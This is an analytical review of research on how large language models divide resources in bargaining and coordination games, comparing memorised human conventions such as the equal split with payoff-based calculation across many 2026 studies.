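In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran this test on responders. The test is part of SILICA, a set of five kinds of game, each paired with published results from human players. SILICA includes versions that change the cover story and a version that changes the payoffs so that the published human behavior is no longer advantageous. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and all of them ran on a single consumer graphics card.

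At first, the same model played both proposer and responder. Seven of nine models never made an offer between 30 and 40 points, so their responders never saw the offers that would show whether they remembered the equal split or worked it out. Bin Tareaf then replaced the proposers with a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50 points, including 33 and 37, and ran twenty games at each offer. Responders faced this schedule under two conditions, one where rejecting an offer earned them nothing and one where it earned them 40 points.

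Of the twelve models, only R1-Distill set its threshold for accepting offers where Bin Tareaf judged that the payoffs required. When rejection paid 40, it rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Its choices agreed with the payoffs 98% of the time, compared with a median of 61% across all twelve models. It was also the only model with reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out its working at length before answering.

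Most of the others responded to the change partly, wrongly or not at all. The table lists six of them, with the average share each offered as proposer in the ordinary game.

| Model | Average offer | Threshold when rejection pays 0 | Threshold when rejection pays 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% | none | 30 |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 50 | 45 |
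| Qwen2.5-14B | 40% | 33 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | none | none |

Bin Tareaf counts Qwen2.5-7B as falling short of the correct threshold. That seems strict, unless the model's answers were erratic near the threshold, because a responder who would get 40 anyway loses nothing by rejecting an offer of 40.

Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in all 540 games, regardless of how many points it would have received for rejecting. It accepted 10 points even when rejecting would have guaranteed it 40. As proposer, the same model offered only 22% of the sum, so it wasn't generous in general, even though its acceptances look like extreme agreeableness.

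Qwen3-32B had no rejection threshold in the ordinary game. When rejection paid 40, it began to reject offers up to 30 but still accepted 33 and 37, which were 7 and 3 points less than it would have received by rejecting. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised boundary, because people also tend to refuse less than about a third. The result is suggestive, but Qwen3-14B's threshold moved to 33, which is just as close to the human figure, and Bin Tareaf counts that as partial adjustment to the payoffs. Testing only one rejection payoff can't show whether a model remembered its threshold or calculated it but adjusted too little. Testing payoffs of 20 and 60 could, because a remembered threshold would stay near 30 instead of moving with the payoff.

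A prisoner's dilemma experiment also suggests that Qwen3-32B follows scripts. In this game, each of two players normally earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. People who play it repeatedly often cooperate for a while and defect at the end. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds, although it gained nothing by doing so.

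Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found the opposite mistake in older Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5B to 32B. In a game where each group member pays into a common fund, the models paid in more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. Yet they didn't defect in the final round, even though the prompt had identified it as final. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of cooperation suited to the type of game and don't work back from its last round.

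Changing a model's mood is another way to detect memory. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced an emotion in each model before it decided whether to accept an ultimatum offer. Sadness and disgust made most models reject offers more often, as they do with people. Neither emotion changes the payoffs, so calculation can't explain the effect. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this behavior from the large literature on the game.

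### What the same models offer

In the ordinary ultimatum game, average offers in SILICA ranged from 20% to 60% of the sum. Seven of the twelve models offered within three percentage points of half. Only Qwen2.5-14B came within five percentage points of the human average of 40%, Bin Tareaf's margin for a match, and no model matched the human average in the dictator game.

The responder results don't explain these offers. R1-Distill followed the payoffs best as responder and made the lowest offers, at 20%, as expected if calculation drives offers down. But Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B offered almost as little, at 22%, and neither showed much sign of calculating. Gemma rejected nearly every offer, even when rejecting earned it nothing.

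Qwen1.5-7B also rejected nearly every offer on the schedule, which went up to half, even though its own offers averaged half. It would apparently reject the split it proposes if a copy of itself offered it. A convention works because each side expects the other to follow it, so Qwen1.5's offers are hard to call a convention, even if they closely resemble one.

The prompt's format alone could change a model's offer. SILICA gives each agent a short persona, which can be written as a sentence, a list or a table, and can label agents with letters or names. When these formats changed, average offers varied by 48 percentage points of the sum in Qwen3-8B and 49 in Qwen3-4B, but not at all in several other models. Bin Tareaf treats these figures as descriptive because each version of the ultimatum game had only two runs of 50 games.

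In the repeated games, which had enough runs for proper statistical tests, changes of form, such as presenting the history as prose, significantly altered behavior in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes of content, such as a selfish persona or moral labels for the actions, did so in 56 of 111. Reacting to content is defensible, since a selfish persona gives the model information about its role, but reacting to form is not. Listing the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A model that calculated from the payoffs or followed a settled norm would ignore the order.

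These results come from one author and from models small enough for a home computer. The link between reasoning training and payoff-following depends on one model, R1-Distill, which completed only part of the program and is distilled, meaning it is a small model trained on a larger one's output. Bin Tareaf deposited an analysis plan about three hours before the first run, but its criteria for telling memory from calculation covered three other games, not the ultimatum game. The thresholds also concern responders, so they can't explain why seven models offer about half as proposers.

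### When half pays and when it doesn't

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues tested proposers more directly in *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026). They paired the dictator game with a "pie game", in which one player divides a pot into two accounts and the other chooses which account to take. A selfish divider who works out the best split should make the accounts equal, because the other player will take the larger one. In their dictator game, the same divider should offer nothing, because the divider keeps the whole pot even if the recipient refuses.

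All eight models that played the pie game divided the pot roughly in half, but their offers differed in the dictator game. Gemma 3 27B offered zero every time there, so its half in the pie game looks calculated. OLMo 2, a 13B model from the nonprofit AllenAI, and Microsoft's Phi 4 offered about half in both games, even though sharing gained them nothing in the dictator game.

The role in the prompt also mattered. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving away about 1% of the pot when it advised "Player A" in the dictator game, but gave about 44% when it played as Player A itself. Llama 4 Scout changed by a similar amount. The payoffs were identical, so these models can evidently produce the selfish answer but don't choose it when they play. The larger Llama in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment also kept more for a user than for itself.

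Cook and colleagues then fitted a standard formula for dislike of inequality. For a divider who gives away a share p of no more than half the pot, the outcome is worth

(1 − p) − a(1 − 2p)

The first term is what the divider keeps, 1 − 2p is the gap between the two players, and a measures how much the divider dislikes being ahead. Each dollar given away costs the divider one dollar and narrows the gap by two, so the best choice is to give half if a is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Converted from logarithms, the estimates of a are about 1.5 to 3.7 for most of the models, 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick and about 0.42 for people. The formula summarizes the choices but doesn't explain where they come from, since a model that had memorised "half" would also get a high value of a.

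### Disguising the game

If the preference were stable, it would persist when the same game was presented as a different story. Cook and colleagues rewrote the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth 100,000 dollars and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the market price and receives the full 100,000. The trader earns the most by offering no discount, just as the dictator in the original game earns the most by giving nothing. Offers generally moved towards zero when the game was disguised like this, and in the currency versions the offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero.

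Cook and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning and think the disguise works partly by making the models less likely to draw on the academic literature. This fits the memorised-experiment explanation, but other explanations fit too, because the disguise also removes the person who might deserve a share. Few human traders would give a bank half of their position out of fairness, so a copied convention of sharing would not apply here either, and trained generosity might not. The result does rule out a fixed habit of answering "half" to any problem with this payoff structure.

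A model may still recognize a disguised game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reworded tic-tac-toe in several ways. Models often identified the game under mild rewording and much less often under heavier rewording, but the quality of their play mostly stayed the same. Bin Tareaf found a similar result in bargaining. When the twelve SILICA models were asked outside the games whether they knew the experiment, their answers predicted none of the behavior in the test for memory.

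### Can we trust the reasons that models give?

Araujo and Uhlig considered a "Parrot Mode", in which models copy answers from the experimental literature. They concluded that it plays little or no role, because most of the models' explanations dealt with the risk of rejection or with fairness and didn't cite experiments.

This is weak evidence against memory. A model can learn from many papers that proposers offer 40% to 50% without being able to name the source. Araujo and Uhlig also limited answers to 200 tokens (short pieces of text) for every model except DeepSeek, which left little room for references. Their warning about trusting such explanations applies here too, since many models still talked about fairness when a change in the stakes or the opponent had moved their offers away from half.

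Cook and colleagues did find explanations that drew on the literature. Phi 4 justified giving away 40% in the dictator game by noting that offers of 40% to 50% "are commonly accepted". That is true of the ultimatum game, but in the game Phi 4 was playing, a refusal would have left it with the entire pot. The model seems to have recalled a result from the wrong experiment, and this mistake is better evidence of memory than a correct citation would be.

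Gemma made the same mistake but reached the opposite answer. Its stated reason for offering zero was an expectation that the other player would take something rather than nothing. However, it was offering nothing, and its payoff didn't depend on whether the other player accepted. Offering zero did maximise its payoff, but the stated reason doesn't support that choice.

Newer models can also act against what they say they believe. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini what it expected its opponent to do, then compared its move with the best reply to that belief. The best reply would have earned more than the model's move in 8.5% of trials when each player had two actions, and in 28.1% when each had three. These were repeated matrix games rather than bargaining, but they show why we can't tell how a model chose its offer just because it describes its opponent sensibly.

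If a model changes its offer when the payoffs change, that is much stronger evidence that it worked out the split than any explanation it gives. Its explanations are still useful for finding errors and suggesting which test to run next.

### Larger models and unfamiliar games

Small models may follow scripts because they calculate badly, in which case larger ones should rely on scripts less. Some frontier models can reason about an opponent. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had models play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against programmed opponents with exploitable habits. The strongest models won more often than people did and appeared to track their opponents in more detail. Training can also teach calculation to a model that lacks it. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic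 Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on freshly generated payoff tables, which they could not have memorised. Afterwards, the models' answers hardly changed when a constant was added to every payoff, a shift that leaves the correct answer the same.

A model that can calculate won't necessarily do so when it divides something. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, invented a game with three representatives, all played by Qwen3-Next-80B and each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose a plan from a menu of four, and the plan took effect only if all three voted for it. Otherwise, each group received a known fallback payoff.

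The voters always respected their outside options. In the final experiment, they approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and in all 83 cases where a party stood to lose points, that party vetoed the offer. This took little calculation, though, because the prompt showed each voter its payoff from the offer next to its fallback. Ali had also screened the model for this ability.

The proposers did much worse. In one game the fallback payoffs were 41, 42 and 42. The second party asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60. The proposer offered 77, 33 and 71 instead, the second party vetoed it, and everyone got the fallback. Another plan on the menu would have paid the proposer 57 and also beaten the fallback for the other two. A proposer that calculated how the others would vote would have chosen that plan. Over 60 games, the proposer reached an agreement that benefited everyone only 6 times.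 When the display also showed how many groups would gain from each plan, it did so 31 times, about as often as a plan picked at random from the menu would have benefited everyone.

This proposer didn't calculate well or show a general habit of fairness, although its instructions gave it a reason to be selfish. We can't tell whether it would have split a sum equally, because it had to pick from a fixed menu. Equal division appears in some new games. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents built on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini requested identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. These equal requests are hard to attribute to memory of a particular experiment.

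Evidence from more realistic negotiations is mixed on whether larger models take outside options into account. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that sellers from the GPT-4.1 series still opened at extremely high prices when their alternatives were weak. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used adapted business-school cases and measured each side's gain over its outside option, as the worked example does. Their 13 models, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, first had to pass a test of whether they would reliably walk away when no deal could beat both sides' alternatives. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate how common this ability is. Walking away from a bad deal is also easier than choosing a good offer, so a frontier model could pass the test and still offer 50 out of habit in the worked example, when 40 would have been enough.

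## Do models settle on the same division when they cannot talk?

A proposer in the ultimatum game can calculate its best offer if it knows what the responder will accept. Players in the Nash demand game can't calculate a single best division, because any two demands that add up to the whole sum, say 100 dollars, form an equilibrium. If they reach an equilibrium on the first attempt, they either got lucky or expected the same division for some reason other than calculation. This makes silent bargaining the cleanest test of whether models share a focal point.

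### What a demand for half earns

Suppose a player expects opponents to demand 50 with probability p and 40 otherwise. A demand of 50 fits within the sum either way, so it earns 50 for certain. A demand of 60 fits only if the opponent asks for 40, so it earns 60 × (1 − p) on average. The two demands are equally good when

60 × (1 − p) = 50

which gives p = 1/6, or about 17%. If more than one opponent in six is going to demand half, it pays better to demand half than 60.

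Asking for less than half makes sense only if some opponents ask for more than half. If opponents demand 60 with probability q and 50 otherwise, a demand of 50 earns 50 × (1 − q) on average and a demand of 40 always earns 40. These are equal when q is 1/5. With these numbers, half is the best demand unless more than five sixths of opponents ask for 40 or more than a fifth ask for 60, so a player doesn't have to be sure that others will ask for half.

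Two copies of one model can arrive at an even split through symmetry alone, without any knowledge of human customs. If both know they will give the same answer, a demand of x earns x up to 50 and nothing above that, so the best demand is 50. An uneven equilibrium such as 60 and 40 would require the copies to give different answers to nearly the same prompt.

Many models coordinate poorly when they cannot talk. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play one-shot games without communicating, and told each copy that the other player was the same model. A score of 1 meant the best joint outcome, 0 the least rewarding symmetric equilibrium and −1 the worst outcome. None of the games involved dividing a sum, but some rewarded players for choosing the same action and others for choosing different ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best outcome in five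 of the seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached it or came close in four. Several open-weight models did well when they had to match but badly when they had to differ. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored above 0 in the matching game but below −0.5 in the game that rewarded different choices. If copies of the same model match this easily, games between different models would better test whether models share a focal point.

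### Models often ask for less than half

Affonso ran the Nash demand game with 100 tokens. When different models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total. Nearly all of this range is below half, the share that most of Schelling's acquaintances claimed.

When both sides ask for less than half, nobody gets the remainder. Two demands of 40 leave 20 of the 100 tokens unclaimed, and two demands of 32 leave 36. Caution explains such low demands better than generosity does. In a dictator game, a player who keeps 40 gives the other player 60, but here a player who demands 40 when the opponent demands 50 gives the opponent nothing extra and leaves 10 tokens unclaimed. By the calculation above, though, caution helps a player only if a good many opponents ask for too much.

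The averages could also hide uneven splits. Like Affonso's ultimatum game, this one apparently lasted ten rounds, so an opponent who saw a steady demand of 40 could safely start asking for 60, and the pair would then use up the whole sum. An average over all rounds can't distinguish this from two cautious players who waste a fifth of the sum every time. Only the first round tests what the models expected before they had seen each other play.

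Affonso also found that a model's demands were unrelated to how often it cooperated in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and concluded that cooperativeness and toughness in bargaining are separate traits. The finding is informative because cooperation rates varied widely among the models that played each other, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. But the most cooperative models, Anthropic's larger ones at about 70%, played only against fixed strategies. Differences between developers also suggest that the traits are related. Anthropic's models, which cooperated most on average, demanded 32% to 41%, while OpenAI's newest models, which include the least cooperative, demanded more. The traits may therefore be related across developers even if they are separate across individual models.

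In a second experiment on models dividing money with each other, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) formed all 276 possible pairs from 23 open-weight models, including each model with itself (*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*). Each pair played five rounds, dividing one dollar in each. After each round, each model saw the other's demand and the written reason for it. In one game, Microsoft's Phi-3 medium first demanded 40 cents, to leave room for the other player, and Gemma 3 1B demanded 50, so 10 cents went unclaimed. In the next round, Phi-3 demanded 45 cents, Gemma demanded 75, and both got nothing.

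Potter and colleagues tested whether models that represent language similarly also bargain better together. They fed the same texts to every model, recorded the internal activity in each layer, and scored each pair's similarity from 0 to 1. More similar pairs earned more. The estimated difference between a score of 0 and a score of 1 was about 30% of earnings with one set of texts and 14% to 16% with three others. Actual scores ranged only from about 0.11 to 0.92, so the estimated difference between the least and most similar pairs was somewhat smaller.

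They then checked whether similar pairs earned more because they made similar demands. The gap between the two demands did not explain the effect, so they concluded that similar behavior was not the cause. But the gap does not determine what a pair earns in this game. Two models that both demand 60 cents have no gap and earn nothing, while demands of 40 and 60 cents have a gap of 20 cents and use the whole dollar. Since earnings depend only on the demands, similar pairs must have made demands that fitted together better. Total earnings don't show whether they did this by both asking for half.

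An older experiment reports the first round separately. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, had ten copies of GPT-3.5 divide 100 coins over 20 rounds without communicating. In the run they describe, the copies began by asking for about 10 coins each, an equal split. Once they could see that this had worked, they asked for more, but their demands totaled over 100 and they received nothing. They then lowered their demands, and the cycle repeated.

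Huang and colleagues also scored 13 models of that period on how close the total demand came to 100. GPT-4 Turbo scored 98 out of 100 and Mixtral 8x7B scored 1. Copies with a high score wasted little, but they did not necessarily divide equally, because ten unequal demands that add up to 100 would score just as well.

### Measuring agreement without a bargain

Matching on a word or a date is simpler than dividing money because neither player is trying to get more than the other, but it can still show what stands out to a model. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues (2010) had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city has 14 questions. One from Nottingham offers a choice of Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening.

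Each question comes with one of three instructions: pick an option, guess what a partner will pick, or coordinate with a partner, where both players score only if they choose the same option. In the basic prompts, the partner is another language model. The models did not play each other live. Their answers were recorded and compared later, which makes no difference in a one-shot game where players cannot communicate.

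To measure agreement, Aharon and colleagues used the coordination index, which is the probability that two players drawn at random from the group chose the same option. If n players answer and m1 of them choose the first option, m2 the second and so on, the index is

CI = [m1(m1 − 1) + m2(m2 − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

They then multiplied the index by the number of options to adjust for chance agreement, which is less likely when there are more options. Suppose ten players answer the question about times of the week, which has five options, and six choose Saturday night and four choose Friday lunchtime. The index is (30 + 12)/90, or about 0.47, and the normalized index is five times that, or 2.33. For this question, random choice gives a normalized index of about 1 and complete agreement gives 5.

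The table shows normalized scores for models instructed to coordinate. The Llama scores pool answers from three 70B models, and the Qwen scores pool answers from two 72B models.

| Questions | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Aharon and colleagues pooled the Llama and Qwen models with OpenAI's two GPT-oss models. On the Nottingham questions, people did clearly better than the models whenever they had a partner to think about. The models did better when the task was simply to pick. People then followed their own tastes and gave more varied answers, while the models gave much the same answers as they had with a partner in mind.

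Part of the models' agreement may come from the order of the list. Their written reasoning often ended with choosing the first option because another language model would do the same. Aharon and colleagues listed each question's options in three random orders and asked the question 30 times in each order. A model that always took the first of five options would therefore give at most three different answers and score at least 1.6 when compared with itself, even if no option stood out. Several of the models' scores are not far above 1.6.

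They also used GPT-5.2 to sort the answers by four features that can make an option stand out: being unique, being the only option without some property, being central and being extreme. They then compared people with GPT-oss-120B. On the Nottingham questions, people used most of these features, whereas GPT-oss mainly chose central options. On the Amsterdam questions, GPT-oss's choices were spread more evenly across the features.

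This preference for the center could also lead to an equal split. When dividing 100 dollars, a model that tends to choose central options could demand 50 because it is the midpoint, without any idea of fairness. The link is speculative, because none of Aharon and colleagues' tasks required a model to name a share of a sum.

### More reasoning did not help, but a prompt about culture did

GPT-oss has three levels of reasoning effort. The higher levels did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse, because GPT-oss-120B would write a long analysis and then choose by position on the list anyway. Extra reasoning can also turn up facts that a partner is unlikely to think of. When people had to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 and guess a partner's choice, they mostly chose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. With a prompt about Nottingham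 and high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

Advice about salience had little effect overall, whether it recommended the option most unlike the others or listed all four features. The prompt about culture raised the pooled models' agreement to the human level or above. On the question about times of the week, it raised the normalized score to 4.74 out of 5 because nearly all the answers became Saturday night.

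However, that prompt changed the partner as well as mentioning culture. In its coordination version, the model and its partner are both from Nottingham, and the partner is a human instead of another language model. The improvement shows that the models can find a human focal point when the prompt directs them to one. It doesn't show that they would use it when they expect to face a machine, as they usually would in a negotiation between agents.

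### Do different developers' models share focal points?

Models from the same family agreed with each other substantially more than the mixed group did. Part of this is models agreeing with themselves, because each family's score includes many repeated runs of the same model, but a partner from another developer is still harder to predict. Potter and colleagues found something similar when they pooled results from the demand game and three other games. Whether two models were the same, came from the same family or were close in size each helped predict how well the pair did, though internal similarity was a better predictor.

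In six coordination games studied by Affonso, all 25 models had coordination rates between 62% and 85%, with no clear difference between developers. These rates show that the models are about equally able to coordinate. They don't show that the models start from the same focal point, because players could adapt over repeated rounds and the rates combine games between models with games against fixed strategies.

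Only two studies, one by Affonso and one by Potter and colleagues, had models from different developers divide a sum with each other, and in both the models could learn from earlier rounds. Sinishaw and colleagues ran single-round games without communication, but they used only copies of one model, and none of the games involved dividing a sum. The most direct test would be to give models from different developers Schelling's 100-dollar problem for a single round and count how many demand exactly 50 dollars.

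### When two focal points compete

A focal point is less useful when another option stands out just as much. In one Nottingham question, the possible prizes are champagne, chocolate, money, nothing and a trophy. People overwhelmingly chose money when they had to coordinate, and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored when they only had to pick a prize, without coordinating. When the prompt recommended the option most unlike the others, the models moved towards "win nothing". That option is the odd one out, but few people would expect a partner to choose it.

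The same prompt changed the models' answers to a question that lists Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. The models had tended to choose whichever option came first, but with the prompt they almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. People mostly chose Florida. The prompt brought the models' coordination index to 2.86, almost the same as the human index of 2.88, even though the two groups favored different answers. A high index within each group therefore does not show whether the groups could coordinate with each other.

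GPT-oss-120B and people often failed to settle on the same answer when they could not talk. Aharon and colleagues drew 50 answers from people alone and 50 from a mixture of people and GPT-oss, then compared the scores. With the basic prompt and the instruction to coordinate, the mixture scored 0.54 lower on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham ones. The culture prompt reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49.

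The conflict is sharper when each player would benefit from a different focal point. In a battle of the sexes, both players want to match, but each prefers a different action. In Sinishaw and colleagues' example, two players who both choose A get 3 and 2 points. If they randomize according to the mixed equilibrium, they often fail to match and average only 1.2 each, so even the player who likes A less does better by giving way. Gemma 4 e4B, a small open-weight model, scored −0.88 against its own copies in games of this kind, close to the worst possible outcome. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed above the equilibrium benchmark, but this was among its weakest kinds of game. Bargainers face the same difficulty when they favor different kinds of equality, as in Roth's lottery-ticket experiments.

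### Dividing discs on a board

The Bargaining Table game comes closer to a real division. Two players, Blue and Orange, each have a square on a 9 by 9 board, with discs of different values scattered around them. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the player they both named gets its value, and if they disagree, each loses 20% of the disc's value. With k discs, there are 2^k ways to agree on everything, and all of them are equilibria because a player who alone changes the assignment of a disc takes a loss on it.

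In one game, Blue's square is in row 6, column 2, and Orange's is in row 6, column 9. The five discs are worth 3, 3, 3, 1 and 2, or 12 in total, and the players can agree on any of 32 divisions. Six of these give each player 6 points, so players who both want an equal division could still disagree about who gets which disc. Giving each disc to the nearer player selects just one of those six, in which Blue gets two of the discs worth 3 and Orange gets the remaining discs. If Orange's disc worth 3 were moved next to Blue's square, the same rule would produce a 9-3 division and conflict with equality.

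None of the reported games is between two models. Aharon and colleagues matched GPT-oss with the recorded choices of university students, using data that Mizrahi and colleagues published in 2020. They also compared GPT-oss with programmed strategies. The table gives total points over ten boards. The discs on those boards must be worth 104 points in total, since two players who claim everything lose 20.8 each.

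| Blue | Orange | Blue's points | Orange's points | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss | People | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| People | GPT-oss | 27.7 | 33.6 | 61.3 |
| Nearest-player rule | People | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Claims every disc | People | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Claims every disc | Claims every disc | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 |

People coordinated better with GPT-oss than with each other, and the points were divided fairly evenly. Orange earned somewhat more whichever side GPT-oss played, and also when two people played together, so the boards may favor Orange. The programmed rule that gives each disc to the nearer player did even better than GPT-oss. GPT-oss's results resemble that rule's, but the totals can't show whether it was going by distance, trying to equalize the points or doing some of both.

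Moving from the 20B to the 120B version of GPT-oss raised its human partners' scores but not its own. With the basic prompt, both versions averaged about 28.5 points as Blue, while the people playing Orange got 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one. More reasoning again made little difference.

Instructing the 120B model to maximize its own payoff didn't help it either. It earned 27.3 points, slightly less than without the instruction, and its human partners still earned 31.5. The programmed player that claimed every disc earned 37.5 because people had assigned discs worth about 49 points to Blue, which more than covered its losses on the rest. The same strategy loses points on every disc against an opponent that also claims every disc.

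## What do models do when an equal split is wasteful?

Dollars and discs are worth the same to both players, so halving them wastes nothing. Halving becomes costly when the parties need different things.

Suppose two agents share 10 units of wood and 10 of stone. Each of the first agent's projects takes 4 wood and 1 stone and earns it 10 points. The second agent's projects also earn it 10 points each, but they take 1 wood and 4 stone. If the agents halve both materials, each has enough for one project and earns 10 points. If the first agent instead takes 8 wood and 2 stone and leaves the rest, each can complete two projects and earn 20 points. The uneven split doubles both agents' points, but to reach it they have to find out that their needs differ.

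### What should be equal?

In this example, the better division gives the agents equal benefit and the greatest total benefit, but often no division does both. Suppose two agents share 10 hours of computing time, and an hour is worth 4 points to the first and 1 point to the second.

| Aim | Hours | Points | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quantities | 5 and 5 | 20 and 5 | 25 |
| Equal benefit | 2 and 8 | 8 and 8 | 16 |
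| Greatest total benefit | 10 and 0 | 40 and 0 | 40 |

All three aims are defensible, and "split it equally" could mean either of the first two. Roth's bargainers faced the same ambiguity when they chose between equal numbers of lottery tickets and equal expected winnings. A dictator game with money can't distinguish the two kinds of equality, because half the money is also half the benefit.

### How often do models halve a resource?

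The game in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* resembles the example with wood and stone. In each round, two agents share 10 units of one material, 10 of another and 6 of a third. Each has a limited budget and three private projects, which need different mixtures of materials and earn different rewards. The agents send up to five messages each and then submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined purchases exceed the supply of any material, both get nothing. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own reward.

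Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, in self-play and cross-play. The scenarios ranged from ones in which both agents could get their best result at once to ones in which their highest joint reward was only about half the sum of their separate best results. All three models had found the best joint plan in every scenario when they worked alone and saw both sides' projects, so they could do the arithmetic.

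In the most competitive scenarios, copies of one model asked for too much far less often when they exchanged messages. They did so in almost 80% of rounds without messages and about 30% with them.

In 12.5% of rounds, the agents made identical requests, which count as equal splits even if the agents divided the other materials unevenly. Sonnet 4.5 made them most often, in 15.9% of rounds, followed by Qwen 3.5 Flash with 12.7% and GPT-5 mini with 10.7%. In 48.8% of the equal splits, the pair missed the highest joint reward. These wasteful cases made up 7.3% of all rounds for Sonnet, 6.7% for Qwen and 4.7% for GPT-5 mini. The paper calls them "perfunctory fairness" and interprets them as a shortcut in which agents propose equal amounts because this is socially acceptable and saves them from asking what the other side needs.

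The 48.8% failure rate for equal splits is close to the overall rate. Averaged over all pairings and scenarios, pairs missed the highest joint reward in about 48% of rounds. The paper leaves open whether the 48.8% includes rounds that failed because the agents asked for too much. If it does, equal splits were no worse than other divisions. If it doesn't, the 48.8% should be compared with the roughly 32% of all rounds that stayed within the supply but fell short of the best result, which makes equal splits look considerably worse. Either way, wasteful equal splits occurred in only 6.1% of rounds, so they can account for at most about an eighth of the failures.

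### When "suboptimal" doesn't mean wasteful

The paper counts a round as suboptimal if the two rewards add up to less than the maximum, even if neither agent could have done better without hurting the other. In one of its scenarios, the first agent earns 9 points for every 5 wood and 1 stone, and the second earns 9 for every 5 stone and 1 wood. Both also have less valuable projects. If they halve the wood and the stone, each completes one project and earns 9 points, for a total of 18. The maximum is 19, which they can reach with a division that gives them 12 and 7 points, or 1 and 18. An agent that is supposed to maximise its own reward has good reason to refuse the smaller share in either of these, and no available division gives both more than 9. Halving is therefore a sensible bargain here, although the paper counts it as suboptimal.

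One recorded game with these projects shows that avoiding an equal split can turn out worse. An agent's partner, GPT-5 mini, proposed 5 stone each. The agent worked out that this would leave it with 4 spare stone, so it suggested taking 2 stone and 8 wood while the partner took 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner accepted. Each agent could still complete only one of its 9-point projects, as with an equal split, although the new division looks better suited to their needs. When the agent submitted its purchase, its private reasoning no longer mentioned the agreement, and it tried to buy all 10 wood to complete two projects. Together the agents had asked for 12 wood, so both got nothing.

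When the highest combined reward requires an unequal split, agents could still be fair over several rounds by taking turns getting the larger reward, but they rarely did. In games where the projects stayed the same, the agent with the higher reward changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time, and the agents switched every time in 2.2% of games.

### Does halving replace asking?

The best evidence for the shortcut explanation comes from a second experiment, in which the prompts showed each agent the other's projects from the start. Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini played 120 games this way. Wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0% of rounds (about 24 of 480) to 1.7% (about 8), so agents evidently split equally less often when they can see that it is wasteful.

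However, agents often halved a material after they had talked about their needs. In one game, an agent asked for 6 of the 10 units of stone and explained that this would let it run a project twice for 18 points. Its partner also wanted 6, so they agreed on 5 each. Here the agents split the stone equally to settle competing claims, rather than as a substitute for asking about each other's needs.

An automated judge found that at least one agent had volunteered concrete details of its projects in 55.7% of rounds. The rate was slightly higher in rounds that stayed within the supply but fell short of the maximum (59.8%) than in rounds that reached it (53.0%). If a lack of disclosure were the main problem, we would expect the opposite, but the judge's labels agreed only moderately with human ones, so a difference this small means little. The difference was larger for appeals to fairness, which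 agents made in 23.6% of the rounds that fell short and 11.9% of those that reached the maximum. Agents may talk about fairness mainly when their interests conflict, and those rounds are harder anyway, so this doesn't show that the appeals caused the failures.

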